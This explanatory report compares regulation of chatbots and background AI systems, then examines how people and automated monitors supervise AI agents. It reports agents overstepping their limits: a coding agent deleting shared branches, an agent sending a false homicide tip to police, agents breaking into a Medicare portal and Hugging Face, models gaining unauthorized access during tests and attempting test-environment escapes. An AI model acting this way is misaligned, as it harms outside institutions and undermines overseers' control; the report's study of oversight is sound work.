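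Some of the rules fit chatbots badly. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) gives the example of the duty to offer recommendations without profiling. A feed can comply by sorting posts by date, but ChatGPT combines several sources into one answer, so it has no ranked list to re-sort. Users can switch off its memory of past chats, but they may still reveal their job, health and politics within a single session, and the chatbot will use all of it to answer.

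Chatbots may also be harder than feeds to audit from outside. Belli (2026) argues in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that researchers can collect what a social media algorithm shows, at least on public profiles, whereas only the user and the company can see a chat. Anyone can put test questions to ChatGPT, but a tester who pretends to be a lonely teenager for an afternoon won't learn what the chatbot says to real ones after six months, which is the kind of harm that stayed hidden in the Peralta case. An auditor can see such conversations only if the company provides its data or users donate their own. The DSA's data access rules could therefore matter even more for ChatGPT than for TikTok.

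### High-risk systems and chatbots in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Its "high-risk" class covers both stand-alone systems in sensitive fields and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. Among the sensitive fields, the law firm Cooley lists employment, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds migration and access to essential services.

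Most of these high-risk systems have no human-like interface. A chatbot that interviewed and scored job applicants would also count as high-risk because of its task, but one that suggests recipes would not. A provider can avoid the full duties if its system performs only a narrow procedural task, though it must still register the system in an EU database. An EU agency's tool for sorting letters by topic, like part of Whitemail, might qualify for this exemption.

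Chatbots have a lighter duty of their own. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that companies must ensure people know they are interacting with AI, unless it is obvious. The duty covers only systems built for a genuine two-way exchange in which the AI communicates directly with a person, so it excludes systems that work solely in the background.

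Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* explains that the Commission's guidelines apply the disclosure duty to agents that can interact with people as they work, such as one that handles correspondence. Communication between machines is exempt unless it is part of a process that ends in an exchange between a machine and a person. An agent would have to disclose that it was AI if it emailed a claimant, but not if it only updated the claimant's file.

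The EU AI Act gives people some right to know about background systems. Since August 2026, organizations that use AI to recognize emotions or categorize people by their biometric data have had to tell the people exposed to it. The Act also requires organizations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, but the EU has postponed this requirement along with the other high-risk rules. It would inform people who don't complain about a loan or welfare score because they don't know about it.

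The postponement came in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in July 2026, nine days before most high-risk duties were due to begin.

| EU duty | Systems concerned | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk assessment and audit (DSA) | First group of very large platforms and search engines | August 2023 |
| The same | ChatGPT | January 2027 |
| Telling people that they are interacting with AI | Chatbots, avatars, some agents | 2 August 2026 |
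| High-risk duties, including human oversight | Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| The same | AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Cooley also lists an August 2030 deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. The Dutch benefits score was one such system, so some of the systems with the worst record may have the longest to comply. Systems on the market before the relevant date can stay there without new obligations unless their design changes significantly.

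For 16 months, a chatbot in the EU will have to disclose that it is AI, while a hiring tool won't yet have to meet the Act's standards for human oversight. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules chiefly because the technical standards that companies needed to prove compliance were not ready, so the delay doesn't show that they care more about chatbots. A disclosure notice needs no such standard. The disclosure duty also demands much less scrutiny, because a chatbot can comply with it and still give dangerous advice.

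Other European law partly fills the gap. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, has restricted significant decisions based solely on automated processing since 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. The European Data Protection Board says that even a recommender's choice of what to show someone could count as such a decision if it seriously affects that person.

### Whether a human overseer improves a faulty system

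The AI Act relies heavily on people to catch the mistakes of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them in use, with measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The legal text, reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, stop the system and "remain aware" of automation bias.

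Awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias, since teaching Skitka's students about their likely errors reduced only one kind of error. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act for placing the duty to make people aware of the bias on the company that provides the system, although the bias also depends on the system's design and the conditions in which people use it. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but it can't give a caseworker with 80 files more time to clear them. The paper also questions whether anyone could easily enforce such a duty.

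For systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data, such as facial recognition, the Act also generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Pairs in Skitka's study did no better than individuals, but they shared responsibility for monitoring. Separate checks should make it harder for each person to leave the work to the other, though both might still make the same mistake.

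*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways a regulator could test whether oversight works, from simple checklists to experiments that measure how well the overseers perform. An inspector with a checklist might confirm that the system has a stop button and that staff have had training. In an experiment, the inspector would plant errors in the caseload and count how many the staff caught. The radiologists and pathologists in the automation bias experiments would probably have passed the checklist, but many would have failed the test with planted errors. Checklists are much cheaper, so companies and regulators will be tempted to settle for them.

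Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argues that such requirements can do harm. According to Green, people seem unable to do what the policies expect of them, as research on automation bias suggests. A policy that lets a government use a flawed algorithm as long as an official has the final say therefore makes the algorithm look legitimate without making it safe. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official.

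In the Dutch benefits case, officials were already handling the files but had no way to judge the scores, so a rule that only required an official's involvement would have changed little.

Michigan's experience is a partial counterexample, because staff who later reviewed MiDAS's fraud findings overturned most of them. People can evidently catch many of an algorithm's errors when they have the records, the time and a reason to doubt it. A caseworker reviewing scores during routine work may have none of these. Green doesn't conclude that governments should drop human review, but proposes that an agency first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should be able to examine both before the agency goes ahead. This would move much of the burden from the individual reviewer to the agency.

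### American rules on chatbots, hiring and prices

The US has no general federal law on AI comparable to the AI Act, so most regulatory activity is in the states. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. That total covers subjects as different as deepfakes and governments' own use of AI, so it doesn't show which kind of interface gets more attention. Individual laws and lawsuits are more informative.

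Rules on companion chatbots came quickly. New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a way to detect when users express suicidal thoughts and refer them to crisis services, and to regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's governor signed a similar law, SB 243, in October 2025, a year after Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI. The California law took effect in January 2026 and lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

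New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023, more than two years before the companion chatbot laws took effect. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgment in hiring or promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test such software every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit requirement is stricter than most of what the companion chatbot laws require.

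Compliance appears to have been very low. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its software influences hiring enough to be covered, and one that decides it does not has nothing to publish. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, considers itself exempt or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance".

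The city did little to resolve it. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the law's first two years, as one would expect if most rejected candidates don't know that software assessed them.

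Candidates sometimes notice signs that software may have rejected them. Derek Mobley, who sued the software company Workday in 2023, says that employers using its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Workday denies that its software discriminates. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Few people apply for enough jobs through the same company's software to notice such a pattern.

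In May 2024, Colorado legislators passed the first wide-ranging state law on AI in important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing. In August 2025 they postponed it, before any company had to comply. As in the EU, the more demanding rules on systems without a human-like interface were passed first and then delayed.

Pricing software is a clearer example of a system that has drawn scrutiny without a human-like interface. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that the software let competing landlords pool private data and keep rents high. RealPage denied wrongdoing, and in November 2025 agreed to a proposed settlement that would restrict the data its software could use. Tenants see only the rent, so they would have little chance of discovering that a neighboring landlord used the same program.

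New York passed a law on personalized prices in the same budget as its companion chatbot law, in May 2025. Since November 2025, companies that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price have had to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The two laws took effect within a week of each other, so in this case, at least, legislators moved as fast on pricing algorithms as on companion chatbots. The notice also gives customers a reason to compare prices.

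### Lawsuits by state attorneys general

A state attorney general can sue on behalf of the public, which matters when each person's loss is small or hard to prove. Attorneys general took action against social media feeds before chatbots. In October 2023, 41 states and the District of Columbia sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram, including their recommendation algorithms, to keep young people hooked. A year later, 13 states and the District sued TikTok on similar grounds. TikTok has also reached a settlement in Alabama, though Martin reports that European officials thought the settlement addressed the recommender less thoroughly than their own case did.

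In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies to warn them about chatbots harming children, and Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026. States had already sued over feeds by then, but the chatbot lawsuit came sooner after the product's launch. Kentucky sued a little over three years after Character.AI opened to the public, whereas Instagram was 13 years old when the states sued Meta.

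### Why chatbots drew a faster response

One explanation for this speed is that harm from a chatbot is easy to picture. A legislator can read out what a chatbot wrote to a suicidal child. A hiring tool's records contain no comparable line, and a table of selection rates by race needs explanation. California passed its law a year after the Setzer lawsuit, which fits this explanation, as does the law's narrow focus on what chatbots say about suicide and what they say to minors.

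But the feeds had cases that were just as vivid. Martin describes the death in February 2022 of 16-year-old Chase Nasca, who had viewed a stream of TikTok videos about sadness and suicide. The Commission issued its findings on that kind of stream more than four years later. A vivid story evidently isn't enough when each video is lawful and the harm lies in the sequence, because a regulator then has to show what the algorithm did. Transcripts make it much easier to show what a chatbot did.

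The other explanation is that regulators regretted how long they had waited on social media. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team on machine learning ethics, argues that they should apply that lesson to chatbots before harm spreads. Belli thinks they have not yet fully done so, because the AI Act and California's law on advanced AI rely mostly on companies assessing themselves. Social media companies also offered researchers access to data voluntarily, and several later withdrew it.

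If this lesson were the main cause, it should have produced the same urgency about other new AI systems, including software that screens job applicants. But Colorado and the EU passed ambitious laws on such systems and then postponed them, while the EU kept to its date for chatbot disclosure. New York's law on pricing algorithms fits a general lesson better. The cost of complying may explain more than either reading. A crisis protocol, an AI label and a price notice are cheap to introduce and easy to check from outside, and legislators enacted all three without much delay. Testing a hiring tool for bias takes data, expertise and an agreed standard, and companies have had more success avoiding or postponing it.

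## How AI agents working in the background are supervised

The EU's rules on human oversight of high-risk AI won't apply before December 2027, so for now the people who build and use AI agents largely decide how closely to supervise them. A person may see every action an agent takes, a few of them, or only its final report. In recent experiments, people who saw every action still approved many harmful or unrequested ones. Some developers now leave most of the checking to software.

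### What a person sees during a run

An agent plans, calls a tool (a program that can, for instance, search files or run a command), reads the result, chooses its next step, and repeats this process until it reports back. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one way this can go wrong. A user asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on a shared server, selected some by their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

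| Step | What happens in this example | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent works out how to find and remove old branches | The plan, if the agent presents one |
| Tool call | It requests a list of branches | A permission request, unless a rule approves it automatically |
| Result | The list comes back to the agent | Often nothing, unless the user opens the log |
| Next step | It picks branches and issues the delete command | Another permission request, or nothing |
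| Report | It tells the user that it has finished | The closing message |

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan can't catch an error in the details of a single command. In this case, a plan to find and delete old branches would have looked just like what the user had asked for. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) divides a run into specification, action and inspection, and argues that effective supervision moves to the first and last stages because the agent acts on its own in between. Supervising this way works well when a reviewer can still reject the agent's code, but less well when the agent has already deleted something.

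People supervise a background agent's run in three main ways. They can approve each action before it happens, review the finished work, or let software monitor the actions and call in a person when necessary.

### Approving each action

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users could therefore review nearly every action and stop an error before it did any harm. They approved 93% of the requests according to an earlier Anthropic article, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures don't prove that users were careless, because attentive users would also approve almost every request if almost all were safe.

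An experiment with planted commands is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with the agent on test projects. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Researchers call this approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention to each request after they have approved many others.

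The testers had none of their own work at stake, which may have made them careless. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what, which may have made them more careful. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, which supports a feature that lets customers run agents for longer. Even so, these problems would have to be very large for 13.6% to be consistent with good vigilance.

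People did better in an experiment with everyday tasks and plain-language requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the participants had assigned. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants whose approval was required for every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks.

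Some of the group's approvals were probably deliberate. Thirty of the 34 people in it let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would want. Excluding that action, the group's blocking rate was 68%. But 12 of the 34 also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Another 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the assistant then asked about an action beyond its task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Perhaps they already felt protected by their rules. The two groups are not fully comparable, because Yan recruited some extra participants only for the group with rules, and people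 in that group saw requests only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask".

In practice, many agent actions never reach a person for approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule to let some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. The company's earlier figures, summarized in jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, show that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. The most experienced users also interrupted the agent at a higher rate, about 9% compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users may therefore review fewer actions but choose them better, although the figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

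Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests. The two rates aren't directly comparable as measures of vigilance, because users may reject a plan just because they want something different. But users probably do scrutinize plans more, since plans are easier to judge than technical commands and appear less often.

Developers also say they check some of an agent's work more closely than the rest. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely the practitioners checked depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was, how much time they had and what an action could lead to. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired.

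Even a careful reviewer can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. An agent may be allowed to read customer records and to send email, but not to email those records to a stranger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to the earlier steps it builds on.

### Working out the review load

Whether people can check every action depends on a simple calculation:

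hours of checking per hour = actions per hour × seconds per check ÷ 3,600

Suppose a company runs ten agents and each takes 120 actions an hour, for a total of 1,200. The people in Yan's experiment who approved everything spent about eight seconds on each decision. At that speed, checking every action would take 2.7 hours for each hour the agents ran, so the company would need three people who did nothing else. If a proper check took a minute, it would need 20. A single reviewer could spend a minute each on 5% of the actions or eight seconds each on 37.5%, so checking more actions would mean spending less time on each.

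*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem oversight saturation and notes that it can exist long before any failure gets past reviewers. Reviewers keep approving requests on time, so a manager who looked only at the queue would see nothing wrong.

Software can reduce the load by filtering the actions first. Anthropic's filter for Claude Code has two stages. A quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of actions in a sample of the company's real traffic, and a slower second stage cut that to 0.4%. For the ten agents, the first stage alone would produce 102 false alarms an hour, which would take a person 1.7 hours to review at a minute each. The second stage would reduce that to about five false alarms, or about five minutes of review.

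The second stage also lets more danger through. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the first stage alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and the two stages together missed 17%. It might seem safer to skip the second stage and send everything the first stage flags to a person. But to match the full filter, that person would have to recognize about 89% of the dangerous actions they saw:

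0.83 ÷ 0.934 ≈ 0.89

Anthropic's testers recognized 13.6%, though they might have been more careful if they had known that a filter had already flagged the command. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a filter that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because reviewers tire.

### Reviewing the finished work

Reviewing only the result interrupts people much less, but they may learn of an error too late to prevent its effects. They can also miss errors that don't show in the result. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. The improvement may have come from this feedback, from practice with the task, or both.

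Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents. Beginner Python programmers resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and advanced ones 57%. Participants who often used AI agents did no better or worse than those who seldom used them, although a modest difference could easily go undetected with only 36 participants.

The same experiment suggests that talking with an agent is not a reliable sign of checking its work. When participants resolved a defect, they spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have used the pauses to read and think. In interviews before the experiment, one user said that even a long exchange with an AI could be mindless if the user's replies were mostly "yes", "no" or a request to fix something.

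Experienced developers take shortcuts too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly, 12 of them from Microsoft. Some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which can let silent defects go unnoticed. Salerno and colleagues also cite work by Gao and others in which proposed code changes written partly by AI were accepted faster than purely human ones, with fewer recorded comments and reviews. This suggests lighter review outside the laboratory, but the changes written partly by AI may have been simpler, so the difference doesn't prove that reviewers were careless.

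Planning with the agent beforehand can reduce the number of errors people have to catch. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents that operated live websites. They compared four strategies that differed in how people delegated the work and how involved they stayed. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people did not improve as much at correcting the ones they could see. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgment.

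A better interface may not make human oversight more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

### Automated checks that call in a person

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A second AI model checks every action except some low-risk ones, such as reading files. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to do the task or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user to approve each action.

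The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment (89.0%). The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the check's decisions, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the check missed were apparently also hard for people to recognize.

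The results on real errors were weaker. In most of the misses Anthropic examined among the 52 real cases, the model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions with automated checks contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose the mode themselves, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

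Sending a person the actions that should be refused doesn't ensure that the person will refuse them. In Yan's experiment, a third group of 44 people supervised the same assistant with help from a model that approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to them. Those ten included all seven that went beyond the task, but people still approved those seven 46% of the time.

AI companies use similar arrangements for the agents they run internally. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When the system finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The evaluation group METR found in October 2026 that OpenAI had for a time left some internal agent activity unmonitored. OpenAI has since widened its coverage.

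### Whether supervising agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make their overseers worse at the job, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four steps:

1. People who use an agent also have to supervise it, and it produces more material than they can properly read.
2. They start to approve requests out of habit.
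3. Because they do less of the work themselves, they gradually lose the skill and awareness they need to judge it.
4. If developers train agents on these approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which weakens oversight further.

The evidence for the first two steps is fairly good. Anthropic's experiment, published in the same month, directly supports the second. The third step relies mostly on research into older automation and other uses of AI, including an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. In the interviews at Microsoft, some developers also said that they feel distant from code they have to review, but Passi helped conduct those interviews, so they are not fully independent of the paper. Dissanayake and colleagues did not find that frequent users of agents were worse at catching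 defects, but their study was too small and too short to rule out a gradual decline. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the fourth step a potential feedback loop.

The paper goes beyond this evidence in arguing that developers should give overseers' needs the same priority as agents' abilities. For example, an interface could ask reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation, or group related actions so reviewers can assess them together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and stop rewarding people for the volume they approve. The paper includes no experiment on whether these measures work for agents, and it acknowledges that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

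One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorize actions in a plan already under way. They partly accept another objection, that better tools would solve the problem, but say no display can fix the fatigue of a long session.

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by removing most of the approvals. Its results support that choice for routine commands, since the software caught far more than the testers did. But the results don't address the concern about lost skill, which Bainbridge raised for automated plants in 1983. A single session with a planted command can't show how well people would judge the rare cases left to them after software had handled the rest for a year.

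### Two incidents that took months to report

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam label kept the tip from harming an investigation but did not show that an AI agent had sent it.

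A month before the false tip, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

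The total delays were almost the same but had different causes. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports only that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the event. The Medicare dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's account and press reports.

| | Philadelphia tip | Medicare portal |
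|---|---|---|
| Agent's action | 18 July | 18 June |
| Developer discovered it | After mid-September | Mid-August |
| Developer told the agency | 7 October | 10 September |
| Delay in detection | More than two months | About 58 days |
| Delay in notification | Less than three weeks | About 26 days |
| Total | 81 days | 84 days |

Most of the delay in Philadelphia came before Anthropic knew what had happened, while nearly a third of the delay in Australia came after OpenAI knew. OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Better monitoring would have shortened the delay before each company knew. It can't shorten the delay afterward, which calls for a deadline for telling the people affected.

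OpenAI discovered the Medicare access while reviewing older activity. It was doing that review because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Without that break-in, the access might have gone unnoticed for longer.

The Australian government then added to the delay. OpenAI had sent its notice to a public inbox that government staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, but didn't tell the country's signals intelligence agency until 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details a week after that. The prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

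Both agents were running inside their developers' own tests or training, where monitoring should be easiest. The incidents are also known only because the companies disclosed them, so the two cases can't be used to estimate how long such errors usually go unnoticed.

### Logs that software can read in full

Background agents are easier to supervise than people's private chats in one way, because their commands leave a record and a company can have software read all of it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic went through more than 141,000 evaluation records and disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. At a minute per record, one person would have needed about 2,350 hours, more than a year of full-time work. By contrast, no adult in Juliana Peralta's life read her conversations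 with a chatbot while she was alive.

Chatbot companies usually have records of conversations too, so they could have software scan those. The advantage in monitoring agents may therefore come more from privacy than from technology. Far more people would object to a company reading what they had told a chatbot about their health or marriage than to it reading its own agents' commands. A company that scans its agents' logs can therefore easily monitor a system that nobody talks to more fully than it monitors private chats.

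An error can go unnoticed even when it is recorded. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the Medicare access. Anthropic announced its July review 12 days after the false tip in Philadelphia, but took about two more months to discover the tip. The review may not have covered it, since the models in the July disclosure had been undergoing cybersecurity tests and the tip came from an exercise with ordinary web pages.

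Some errors are also hard to recognize in a log. Software can easily spot a command to delete a database, but when an agent fills a gap in its instructions with an assumption, the log may look normal. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether automated monitors can find consequential choices like this that the agent never showed the user.

Outsiders can use these logs only if a company shares them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. It recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for 81 days, but Anthropic held the log that showed who had sent it.

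## Ways to direct scrutiny by stakes

An organization can't closely check everything its AI systems do, so it has to decide where checking would prevent the most harm. The interface is a poor guide to where that is. A chatbot that answers questions about office parking needs less checking than one that talks to suicidal teenagers, and software that sorts letters by topic needs less than software that stops someone's benefits.

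### Ranking systems by possible harm

A simple way to rank systems is to estimate how much harm their faults do:

expected loss per week = outputs per week × fault rate × loss per fault

For example, an office chatbot might give 10,000 answers a week, of which 2% are wrong and waste $5 of somebody's time. A benefits score might make 500 decisions a week, of which 1% are wrong and cost a claimant $4,000. With these invented figures, the weekly losses are:

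- chatbot: 10,000 × 0.02 × $5 = $1,000
- benefits score: 500 × 0.01 × $4,000 = $20,000

The score does 20 times as much harm as the chatbot, but managers will probably hear more about the chatbot because it makes 200 mistakes a week and the score makes five. Ranking systems by harm works only if the organization counts losses to claimants and other outsiders as well as its own.

When to check a system depends partly on whether the harm from its errors can be undone. An insurer can correct an underpaid claim months later, so it can review a sample after payment. Nobody can undo the harm from a missed suicide warning, so checks for missed warnings have to come early enough for someone to help. If a system affects many people, that is a reason to check it soon after every change, because a new fault could reach thousands of them before the next scheduled review.

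Someone must also be responsible for each check. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for assigning this work. An organization first chooses the layers of oversight it is responsible for, then describes the task, the AI system and the people involved. For each layer, it writes down how overseers will monitor the system, assess risks, decide whether to act, and intervene.

In their hiring example, software transcribes video interviews and scores each applicant's suitability. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. The hiring manager gets a warning when the audio or transcript is poor, and can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups and can stop the software. A compliance officer decides whether reported problems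 amount to unfair treatment.

When Gaube and colleagues filled in the template for this example, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They also tried the template on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but did not measure whether using it reduced harm.

### Inventories and public registers

An organization can rank only the systems it knows about, so it needs an inventory. A public register lets outsiders see some or all of that inventory. A register matters most for faceless systems, because people can't discover them through use.

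In 2024, the Dutch national register contained only 5%, or about 22, of the 433 AI systems that 70 government organizations reported using then or earlier, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). Some of these omissions may not have mattered much, because 167 of the 433 systems were experimental. But even if every registered system was among the other 266, the register covered less than a tenth of those.

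The organizations had not weighed the risks of more than half their systems against the benefits. They rated 30 systems as high-risk, according to the court's Dutch-language report (Algemene Rekenkamer). They had a reason to keep that number low, because a high-risk rating brings strict requirements under the EU's AI Act. Ranking by stakes can fail if the people who run a system also decide how dangerous it is. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit from the AI output they approve, and the same principle could apply to risk ratings.

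Dutch ministries have since been filling the register. The climate and green growth ministry, KGG, aimed to publish all its high-risk systems by the end of 2025, but noted that the number of algorithms keeps changing. The defence ministry, Defensie, began its inventory in late 2023 and expected part of it to take until the end of 2025. It would then consider whether it could publish the results. Smaller public bodies more often lag in controlling AI because they have less capacity, according to the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

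Britain's algorithm register grew from fewer than ten tools in 2022 to about 80 in 2025, after the government made registration mandatory for central departments in February 2024. Knowing how complete the register is would also require a count of the tools that departments should have registered. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that nobody outside the departments verifies the entries and that departments face no penalty for leaving a tool out.

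Entries can also go out of date. In 2022, two English police forces registered a planned tool for grading the risk of further domestic abuse. In the entry, they listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 the forces had put the tool on hold, but the entry did not include this change or the assessment.

Algorithm registers may leave out the systems that most need scrutiny. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites research showing that early registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki covered mostly uncontroversial uses and excluded welfare-fraud detection and predictive policing. The EU's planned database of high-risk systems will have a non-public section for law enforcement, migration and border control.

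A narrow definition of AI can have the same effect. Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS applied simple rules, so a register limited to machine learning would have omitted both. Dutch ministries also look for "impactful" algorithms, which the Ministry of Defence defines as those that have direct legal consequences for people or influence how the government classifies them. Because this definition depends on a system's effects on people, it would include Robodebt.

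China gives companies a much stronger reason to register, because they can't legally launch a public-facing AI service without doing so. Its register began with recommendation algorithms in 2022 and had 5,822 entries by November 2025, about 87% of them for generative AI. But the public sees only brief summaries, which the regulator releases as batches of Word documents. Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify the detailed reports companies submit.

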